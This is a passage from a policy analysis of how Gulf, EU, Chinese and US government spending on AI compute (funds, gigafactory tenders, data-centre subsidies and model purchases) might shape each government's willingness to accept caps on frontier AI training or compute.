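A fund looking for the best return might move its money from AI to something else, and once it had sold its shares it would have little reason to oppose a limit on frontier AI. MGX's holdings in the developers fit this description well, since MGX backs rival developers, manages outsiders' money and is considering sales. Little is public about the Qatari and Kuwaiti holdings, but they also look like ordinary financial investments.

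The domestic projects look more like an attempt to build a new export industry. Reuters describes the Abu Dhabi campus as central to the UAE's effort to shift its economy away from oil, and EnterpriseAM describes Saudi Arabia's plan as using cheap power to export compute. Both governments are paying for power supplies before most of the customers have arrived. The UAE also gave up AI ties with China and is still building within range of Iranian missiles. An investor interested only in returns would be unlikely to do either when it could buy shares in American data centres instead.

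G42's plan to change its ownership is further evidence that the UAE wants more than investment returns. According to Hindustan Times, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 intends to become an American company owned mostly by American investors. The UAE would then receive a smaller share of G42's profits, but it might have more secure access to chips.

The evidence therefore favours the view that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are investing in compute to replace oil income, although neither is close to doing so. The two industries also overlap. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that in November the Emirati national oil company, ADNOC, agreed to use OpenAI's systems to plan drilling and production. If the two governments do see compute as a replacement for oil, they should be more willing to accept a cap on training than a limit on how many chips they may host,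 because they could still sell compute under a training cap. Selling MGX's shares would barely change that preference.

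## Can the EU fund AI gigafactories and still regulate frontier AI?

The Gulf states buy shares in AI developers and build their own data centres, whereas the European Union mostly plans to be a customer. It wants private companies to build up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres that train and run AI models, and has offered to buy computing time from them. The EU also has a binding law on the most capable models. If investing makes governments more lenient regulators, changes to that law could be evidence of it.

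### From €200 billion to €1 billion

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI at a Paris summit in February 2025. InvestAI was a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories. Private investors had pledged about €150 billion of the total. The Commission also proposes EU laws and enforces some of them.

The Commission opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. By then it expected about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors, as Stan reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). Two Czech articles, e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* and Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, describe the €10 billion as half the public support the Commission had planned. The comparison is inexact because the Commission had also hoped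 to attract other investors' money into the original fund.

Most of the €10 billion is not committed. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, runs the tender. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) commit the EU to no more than €1 billion, from the budget that ends in 2027. Another €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which is still under negotiation. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, so the firm public total is about €2 billion, or less than 7% of the €30 billion headline figure.

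The tender has two parts, called lots. The chip counts below are in H100-equivalents.

| | Lot 1: medium sites | Lot 2: large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase (firm) | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase (not yet budgeted) | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
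| Deadline for bids, as of early December 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

If all seven sites reached only their minimum full size, they would have 600,000 H100-equivalents in total, fewer than the 690,000 that the largest data centre in Epoch AI's series had in March 2026. Bidders may build more, but they will not receive extra EU money for it.

### How the EU would buy computing time

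Under the specifications, the consortium that wins a site has to finance and build it. The purchase then works as follows:

1. The consortium has up to 18 months after signing to get the first phase running and pass a technical audit.
2. The EU and the member states involved then pay in instalments over five years, at a price agreed in advance, for a guaranteed share of the computing time.
3. If the next EU budget provides the money, the authorities sign further contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size.

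The EU's payments cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. With equal national payments, the public share can reach 34% of equipment spending, but the consortium pays for buildings, electricity and staff. If a hypothetical site spent €4 billion on equipment, €1 billion on buildings and €2 billion on running costs, public buyers would pay at most €1.36 billion, about 19% of the total, and would receive computing time in return.

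The 17% cap also makes the €1 billion ceiling for a large site hard to reach. A consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to qualify for the full amount, while EuroHPC JU estimates the whole cost of a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more.

These contracts would expose the EU to little direct loss from a limit on frontier AI. It would own no shares in the sites and would start paying only once they were running. Under a training cap, the EU could still use its computing time to run existing models. Ready-made AI services, such as access to models already hosted on the site, make up 50% of the initial public purchase at medium sites and 40% at large ones. Under a construction ban, the builders and their lenders would lose money on unfinished sites, but the EU would not yet have paid anything.

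A cap could still defeat one of the gigafactories' purposes. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists large-scale frontier training among the services the sites will offer. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁷ in more than nine months. The lowest proposed cap would therefore rule out frontier training there, while the highest would barely constrain a single site.

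The EU would also gain some control over the sites. A public body would monitor who uses them. Major changes of ownership would need its approval, as would access for foreign users who might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. This screening would also cover capacity rented to American cloud companies. These powers, which resemble a golden share, concern security and ownership, but the monitoring could also help inspectors enforce a compute cap.

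### Which member states have more at stake?

Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Some have a larger interest than the EU itself. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that Spain's government belongs to a bidding consortium with the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. In October 2026, five weeks before a general election, Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said he was convinced that Spain would host one of the first sites.

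Portugal plans a joint bid with Spain. It has authorised up to €200 million for computing time between 2027 and 2033 and expects total investment of about €4 billion in its part of the project (ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA*, 2026). In November its cabinet guaranteed the site a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, which is at most 260 megawatts (ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica*, 2026). If no site in Portugal wins, the national commitment ends, because EuroHPC JU does not require countries that aren't chosen as hosts to support sites elsewhere.

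### Why are the bids late?

The Commission first aimed to hold the competition at the end of 2025. But EU governments did not approve the necessary change to EuroHPC JU's rules until 9 December that year, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’*, and the tender opened more than seven months later.

The original deadline for both lots was 12 November 2026, but in October EuroHPC JU moved it to 3 December. Infobae's sources said that nobody had yet submitted a bid, although companies often bid in the last days before a deadline. In early November EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline again, to February. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. On 25 November EuroHPC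 JU gave Lot 2 bidders until 30 December so that they had more time to prepare their proposals, according to El Derecho.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called the delay "very regrettable" but said member states had asked for it. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), she says the Commission expected four or five proposals and received 77, for 60 locations. Those were only expressions of interest, which cost far less to prepare than a bid worth billions.

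Some potential bidders now doubt that they would find enough customers. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, three participants told the news site Reporter that scepticism about the business model is growing. Industry experts told Reporter that very few companies want to rent chips to train their own models. They also objected that the tender splits computing equally between training and running models, while they estimate current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running.

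This objection is partly based on a misreading of the specifications. The equal division applies only to the public purchase at medium sites, and it is between development platforms and ready-made services. Customers can use the development platforms to run models as well as train them. The doubts about demand are more serious, because the public buyers would take only part of each site's capacity.

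Some of the data centres may be built without EU support. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building one near Prague that it could expand into a gigafactory. e15 reports that the data centre will operate even if its bid for EU money fails, so losing the money would leave such a company with a smaller site.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which governments and the European Parliament agreed in December 2023, covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must document how the models work, give information to companies that build on them, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

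The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

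These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, so this part of the Act could limit releases.

None of this caps training. A developer that meets the Act's other requirements can exceed 10²⁵ FLOP as often as it likes, or train a model ten times larger. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development in September 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already written much of what he wanted into law. The point holds for outside evaluation of models, but the EU has no rule on how quickly developers may advance.

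The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, credit decisions and safety equipment. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for frontier models stayed in force.

### France and Mistral in 2023

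The strongest European resistance to rules for frontier models came before InvestAI. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties.

France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, which three researchers had founded in Paris in April 2023. In June, the company raised €105 million from investors led by the American venture capital firm Lightspeed. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, was also a shareholder. Mistral had public help with computing too, and in *Mistral 7B*, the October 2023 paper describing its first model, it thanked EuroHPC and the operators of Leonardo, a partly EU-funded supercomputer in Italy, for their resources.

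The value of Bpifrance's shares is unlikely to explain France's position. Even if the bank had supplied the entire €105 million, that would have been a tiny part of the French state budget. France's hopes for Mistral probably mattered more. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company, held shares in it and publicly argued against strict rules. Days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. Germany also had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha, but Italy signed the joint paper even though it had no comparable company.

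The three governments wanted a voluntary system, but the final Act made the duties binding. It still exempted some open-source models from some of the duties, and it set the systemic-risk threshold well above the compute used for any model Mistral had released by then. Bpifrance joined larger investments in Mistral in 2024 and 2025, after France had opposed binding rules, so France's main public investment in the company cannot have caused that opposition.

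### Did funding soften the rules?

The Commission did loosen some rules while it was planning the gigafactories, as the dates show.

| Date | Funding | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Von der Leyen announces InvestAI | The Commission plans to withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI |
| August 2025 | The EU says it intends to buy $40 billion of American AI chips | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
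| November–December 2025 | EU governments approve rules for gigafactories | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| July–August 2026 | The gigafactory tender opens | The Omnibus takes effect, and the Commission gains enforcement powers over frontier developers |
| September 2026 | Bidding remains open | The Commission has sent its first requests for information |
| November 2026 | The Commission proposes a technology equity fund | A Commission envoy recommends simpler AI rules |

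The Commission kept the rules for large models, which it would have had most reason to weaken if the gigafactories had made it more protective of frontier AI. It also began using its new powers within six weeks by sending requests for information, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*.

Postponing the high-risk rules could still help the gigafactories indirectly. Hospitals, banks and manufacturers may adopt AI sooner if compliance costs less, and some would need to rent computing power. But the delay has several other possible explanations. The Commission's official reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

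The investment and the lighter rules also both fit a policy that predates InvestAI. In September 2024, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi published a report on European competitiveness, requested by von der Leyen, that recommended more computing capacity and simpler digital regulation.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, whose investors had pledged the €150 billion for InvestAI. Investment could plausibly affect regulation in this way, because the Commission needed money from people who wanted lighter rules. The companies got a delay for high-risk uses, but not for general-purpose models.

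The United States was also pressing the EU to relax its technology rules. Vice-President JD Vance criticised European regulation at the summit where von der Leyen launched InvestAI. The United States had a commercial interest in the gigafactories too. El Derecho reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get chips, and that it presented the letters as part of the EU's trade agreement with the United States. Trade pressure could have encouraged the EU both to buy chips and to relax its rules, but it does not explain why the EU kept its obligations for frontier models, which fall mainly on American companies.

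The dates therefore give little support to the idea that funding the gigafactories led the EU to soften its regulation of frontier AI. But they are a weak test because the EU had firmly committed only €1 billion and had not yet paid for any computing time.

The Commission's financial interest could soon grow. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri* reports that the Commission has proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, and that its envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, wants to increase Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. If the fund bought shares in Mistral, the Commission would be enforcing the AI Act against a company whose losses it shared. Comparing how it treated Mistral before and after the purchase would be a better test of whether investment affects enforcement.

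### What European leaders said about slowing down

The Commission gave three different answers in three days to Amodei's appeal of 12 September 2026. On 14 September, reporters asked its technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whether the Commission wanted frontier development to speed up or slow down. He said it favoured innovation that complied with the AI Act, and that companies had to prove their services were safe.

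The next day Virkkunen said a deal to slow AI development was not very realistic because someone would always want to accelerate. She compared AI to nuclear technology and called instead for an international agreement on safety rules (Levante-EMV, *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global*, 2026).

On 16 September von der Leyen backed the developers who wanted to slow down. She told the European Parliament that if the people building the technology were clear that it was time "to pace the frontier", "then we should be too", according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She promised to invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts, and to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluation, verification and security.

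Von der Leyen went further than Virkkunen, but she did not propose a binding ceiling or a treaty. Her offer to support "ongoing industry efforts" left the pace to the companies. The gigafactory commitments were the same on all three days, so they cannot explain the differences between the answers. Virkkunen, the most doubtful, is responsible for both the gigafactories and the AI Act, but the reason she gave was that others would push ahead, not that Europe had investments to protect. If she meant rival countries, her reason corresponds to the security cost C in the earlier rule.

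Europe would also lose less than the United States from a global slowdown. The EU has few frontier developers and would lose little tax revenue from them, and a pause might give Mistral time to catch up. Von der Leyen's support for a slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of willingness to accept losses from limiting AI than the same statement from an American president would be.

Member states have talked more about catching up than about safety. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, where they heard from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about its dangers. cash.ch's *Von der Leyen* reports that the leaders discussed safety but concentrated on keeping up with the United States and China. Macron said afterwards that Europe had no time to lose and should give European technology companies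 their first large orders.

Spain's government was part of a consortium bidding for a gigafactory when it proposed making technology executives criminally liable, an idea Virkkunen said she wanted to know more about. This shows that a government can invest in AI and still favour tough penalties, although such penalties would not cap the size of a training run.

Von der Leyen was still making both arguments on 3 December. caleaeuropeana.ro's *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports that she called for clear rules and human control of AI, while the Commission worked to strengthen Europe's computing power, chips and models. EU leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Bids for the medium-sized gigafactories are due the day before.

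## How does China direct money into compute, and which limits could it accept?

China's national and local governments usually pay earlier than the EU, which would start paying for computing time only after private companies had built the sites. China's governments buy shares in chipmakers, subsidise data centres and use state-owned companies to build them. A limit on frontier AI could therefore hurt one part of the Chinese state badly while helping another.

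### Funds that buy shares

China registered the third phase of its chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, on 24 May 2024. This phase has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) of capital from 19 shareholders, according to TechNode (2024). The finance ministry is the largest shareholder with about 17%, or 60 billion yuan, followed by an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank with 10.5% (The Star, *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector*, 2024). Other state banks and investment firms linked to local governments also own shares. China's earlier efforts to build a chip industry led to some notable failures and corruption scandals as well as successes (Fortune, 2024).

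A national AI fund with about 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. The Big Fund's third phase is one of its investors, so their totals partly overlap. In March 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, announced a venture capital fund for young companies in AI and other technologies. The NDRC hoped the fund would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, much of it from local governments and private investors.

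The chip fund would lose more from a limit on how many chips companies could make or buy than from a training cap, because chipmakers would keep their other customers under a training cap.

The state also holds very small stakes with special rights in private technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Like the American golden share in U.S. Steel, such a stake gives the government influence with almost no financial risk.

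### Data centres, vouchers and cheap power

In 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to put data centres in western provinces, where energy is cheap, and connect them to customers in the east. Solar power can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in some eastern regions, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Local governments added subsidies, tax breaks and lower rents, and 633 large data centres were running under the programme by 2024.

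The next stage of investment would be much bigger. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. This is a forecast, not a budget, and the NDRC said companies would provide most of the money.

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported a draft government plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology (relayed in The Standard, *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, 2026). Avcioglu's *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that the money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds,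 and that Beijing had not confirmed the plan. If the plan goes ahead, the government will have to repay the bonds even if a limit leaves the data centres without customers. China Mobile is already building gigawatt-scale sites, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

Since 2023, local governments have also issued computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting compute and vary in value from place to place. A limit that reduced demand for compute would save these governments money on vouchers, but they might have to support the data centres that lost business.

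Data centres that use Chinese chips have been able to get electricity subsidies of up to 50% since November 2025. Goldman Sachs estimates that these chips do only 10–30% as much computing per watt as imported ones, according to UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). At 20%, a data centre would need five times as much electricity for the same work. Even at half price, its power bill would be two and a half times as high as with imported chips at the full rate. The subsidy makes much more sense as a way to build up a domestic chip industry than as a way to get cheap compute.

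### How much of the investment is public?

Estimates of the public share range from about a tenth to a half, depending on the counting method. The lowest estimate starts from a Reuters review of government procurement documents, published by Malay Mail (2025), which found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres in 2024, ten times the previous year's total. For comparison, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, estimates that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu made about $35 billion of capital investments that year. The four companies expect to spend about $100 billion in 2026.

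| Comparison | Public investment | Private investment | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement documents and four private companies, 2024 | $3.4 billion | $35 billion | 9% |
| Average year of the draft plan and the same companies in 2026 | $59 billion | $100 billion | 37% |
| Draft plan as part of the NDRC's five-year forecast | 2 trillion yuan | 2 trillion yuan | 50% |

All three figures are rough. The procurement total probably leaves out most of what the state telecom companies spend from their own budgets. The four private companies also invest abroad and in things other than AI, and some of the money in the draft plan would come from bank loans and private capital. The 50% figure holds only if the NDRC's forecast covers the same kind of spending as the draft plan. But if the four companies kept investing $100 billion a year, they would spend about 3.4 trillion yuan in five years.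 With the draft plan, the total would be 5.4 trillion, well above the forecast.

The middle estimate is the most useful guide to the next few years, provided the government adopts the draft. Under that estimate, the state would be a very large investor, but private companies would still provide more than half of the money. The NDRC's statement that companies provide most of the investment doesn't show that private companies do, because state-owned firms such as China Mobile are also companies.

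### Idle data centres

Many of the data centres that local governments supported have too few customers. Four sources told Reuters in July 2025 that typical use was around 20–30%. A project manager said investors and local governments had often built without checking demand because they expected government bodies and state companies to buy the computing time. A chip company employee said in The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) that provinces also wanted to stimulate their economies.

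A JPMorgan report's estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres might be idle is less reliable. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) objects that the estimate mixes ordinary data centres with those built for AI. For AI computing centres, the article gives an average use of about 30%, a figure from a research institute at the server maker Inspur. It also warns that "use" can mean at least five different things, including the share of racks that contain equipment and the share of time that chips are busy. At one centre in western China, fewer than half of the racks were full and the installed servers were less than 30% busy. The centre therefore used less than 15% of the capacity it had room for, and cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

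Companies that train and run leading models, by contrast, can't get enough advanced chips. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, blames the unused capacity on incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch between supply and demand. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), SemiAnalysis calls it a lazy assumption that China's data centres are empty. Both that view and the reports of idle sites can be right, because SemiAnalysis's count of more than 1,000 facilities covers over 60 operators, while most of the reports concern local projects.

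Beijing has tried to stop the waste. Xi Jinping, China's president, asked local officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In 2025 the NDRC banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects and tightened its checks on new data centres. Developers cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

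### What different limits would cost

The central government wants economic growth and independence from American suppliers. Provinces want construction and tax revenue, state telecom companies want tenants for their data centers, and private developers want the best chips they can get, including foreign ones. Each would therefore lose something different under a limit on frontier AI.

| | Training cap | Cap on chip numbers | Freeze on all compute at present levels |
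|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | Loses a chance to overtake the United States through scale | Its chip funds lose sales | The American lead becomes permanent |
| Provinces | Little, if demand for running models holds up | New sites may stay empty | Unfinished sites lose their value, but idle ones may find customers |
| State telecom companies | Some large tenants | Room to expand | Most of their planned growth |
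| Private developers | Larger models, though American rivals lose them too | Chips they already struggle to get | Any chance of matching American compute |

A training cap would probably do the least damage to China's public investments. Huxiu reports that in 2023 and 2024 local governments planned many computing centres for training, but most customers now want to adapt or run existing models. A cap would allow that work to continue.

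The same cap would also restrict American developers sooner, because they have more compute. The United States would keep an advantage in running models and testing new algorithms, but Chinese developers could catch up in the size of their training runs.

China's government would find the lowest proposed cap harder to accept, because that cap would forbid another training run as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-R1.

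China should prefer a limit on computing capacity to one on power or the number of physical chips. If a treaty allowed each country 5 gigawatts of AI data centres, American companies could run about 5 million H100-equivalents. Goldman's estimate implies that Chinese companies using domestic chips could run only 0.5 to 1.5 million, assuming imported chips are as efficient as H100s. Under a limit set in H100-equivalents, China could match the United States by using more chips and electricity, at a higher cost.

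A freeze would be worst for China, because China is behind the United States. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds at the end of 2026, compared with more than 24 in China. The gap in AI compute is probably wider, since Chinese data centres rely more on weaker chips. China also has about 20 gigawatts under construction or planned, which a freeze would leave unfinished or empty.

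An equal ceiling for both countries would avoid this problem, but the United States would probably reject it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the United States had 10 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million. A ceiling of 10 million would stop American growth while letting China grow fivefold. A ceiling of 2 million would force the United States to switch off four-fifths of its chips. China could therefore support an equal ceiling without expecting to have to comply with it.

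### What Beijing says about limits

China's official documents describe AI's dangers as serious and also call for more AI development. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as bringing unprecedented opportunities and risks. The plan calls on countries to build computing power and data centres faster but proposes no ceiling on either, according to the translation in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

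Beijing followed the plan with an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. RCC, an association of communications authorities, lists aligning technical standards and supporting open-source software among WAICO's main functions. WAICO could one day host talks on limits, but the United States would need to take part.

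Xi opened Shanghai's annual AI conference the next day. He said AI must always remain under human control and called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also described AI as a new engine of economic growth and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", probably a reference to American chip controls. The same day, the NDRC and other departments published a plan to improve access to computing power around the world, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

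China's clearest conditions for talks with Washington came from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that a post from the account said the United States should first prove that its AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The post carries less authority than a ministry statement, and its conditions concern transparency, which would help inspectors enforce a limit but wouldn't restrict training.

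Two weeks later, reporters asked the foreign ministry about Dario Amodei's appeal for slower AI development. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He said all parties should work together.

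Amodei had not proposed an equal limit, so Guo's answer is little evidence of whether China would accept one. In his essay, Amodei called for cooperating with China on pacing AI while continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that from Beijing's perspective it was unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's compute. A government with no money in AI might also have objected to such a proposal.

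Beijing also has its own reasons to fear advanced AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that "hostile forces" could use it to threaten China's political system, and that American models could find weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure. These fears increase B, the value a government puts on the harm a limit would prevent. But they also increase C, its security cost, because Chen's main worry is AI in foreign hands. He also accused foreign spy agencies of using AI to harvest Chinese data, so he might see American inspectors in Chinese data centres as another threat.

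### Could Beijing halt an industry it has paid for?

State investment may commit China to continued growth in compute. Banks, provinces and telecom companies have all invested in data centres, and officials expect AI to raise productivity across the economy. When the NDRC warned against disorderly competition in AI in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the government appeared to want better planning without slowing overall progress. China's AI computing capacity has kept growing since then, reaching 2,185 exaFLOP per second in June 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

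Others point to the Communist Party's power to stop an industry quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market launch of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. They fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. In July 2021, the government barred companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, which destroyed most of a large industry within months.

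Bitcoin mining is a closer parallel to AI, since it also uses halls full of specialised chips. China banned it in 2021. Cambridge University's estimate of the country's share of world mining fell from 44% in May to almost nothing in July, but was back above 20% by September, apparently because some miners had carried on in secret. A frontier training run would be harder to hide than a small mining operation, since it needs thousands of linked chips in one place. But the episode suggests that a domestic ban would not reassure the US government without inspections.

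These cases show that Beijing can act fast. They are weaker evidence that it would act against AI, because the government wanted less private tutoring and Bitcoin mining and had made neither industry a national priority. It also eased the pressure on technology companies once growth slowed. In February 2025, Xi met Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and other executives to encourage private business.

Steel is a better test of whether public ownership makes limits harder to impose. Between 2016 and 2018 the government closed about 150 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity, much of it in state companies, and set aside money to resettle workers from steel and coal. It has also restricted local data centres, a smaller example from AI itself. In both cases Beijing imposed losses on parts of the state to reduce overcapacity and improve the return on its investments. A limit on frontier AI would instead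 require it to give up returns for safety.

State money therefore seems to do little to protect a particular project or company from the central government. The government is much more committed to AI as a whole. Its investments may have strengthened that commitment but did not create it, since it is older than most of the spending. In 2017, seven years before the third Big Fund, the government published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

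### Which limits look negotiable?

A training cap that applied equally to both countries is the most plausible of these limits, especially if the United States also loosened its chip controls. Data centres could still run models, and the cap would restrict American developers first. Rebecca Arcesati, introducing an essay by the scholar Di in *China's AI Strategy*, observes that the Chinese leadership has so far favoured practical uses of AI over pursuing superintelligence. If she is right, a cap might also suit Chinese policy. Some Chinese developers would still object, since DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's goal.

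Beijing is also beginning to discuss the dangers that might justify such a cap. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that China has talked more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI while investing heavily in the technology. The network of institutes it describes represents China in international discussions but did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. China would need this network or another agency to be able to run such tests in order to check that its own developers were obeying a cap.

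A freeze at present levels looks close to unacceptable to China, and so does any limit on domestic chipmaking. Either would leave the country dependent on, or permanently behind, a rival that already restricts its supplies. Beijing would object for that reason even if it had not invested in the Big Fund.

An equal training cap would do little harm to the Chinese state's investments, so it would be harder to blame those investments if China refused to discuss one. If the United States offered to ease its chip controls in return and China still refused, more likely reasons would be distrust of American compliance and fear of foreign inspectors.

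## Does buying frontier AI give a government an interest in its growth?

China's governments own shares in chipmakers and pay for data centres, but a government can also acquire an interest in frontier AI by becoming a customer. The EU plans to buy computing time. The US government mostly buys access to finished models. In 2026 it punished one supplier for restricting a model's use, and it also restricted the release of models.

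### How a purchase becomes a stake

An agency that has just subscribed to an AI model can still cancel and go back to working as before. That gets harder as analysts draft with the model, programmers connect it to databases and managers leave vacancies unfilled. Losing the model would then mean hiring and retraining people and rebuilding software.

This dependence gives the agency a reason to protect the models it already uses, but not necessarily a reason to want better ones. A training cap would leave existing models running, so it would mainly hurt customers who were counting on improvement.

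Budgets can create an expectation that models will improve. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a department saves $2 billion a year with today's models, and its 2029 budget assumes that their successors will save it $5 billion. If a training cap prevented those successors, the department would still save $2 billion, $3 billion less than planned. An order withdrawing all the models would leave it $5 billion short. If the budget had assumed no improvement, the cap would cost the department nothing, as long as the supplier stayed in business.

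Armed forces also care how their models compare with a rival's. Doug Matty, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2025 that adopting AI was helping to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". A military that plans around this advantage will resist a limit that binds only its own country. It has less reason to resist an equal cap, which might preserve its lead if both sides complied. In the earlier rule, military purchases therefore mainly raise C, the harm to security if rivals ignore the limit.

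### What governments have agreed to buy

Matty was speaking as his office, the CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes them as two-year contracts. The Pentagon may pay at most $800 million in total, but it could have committed much less.

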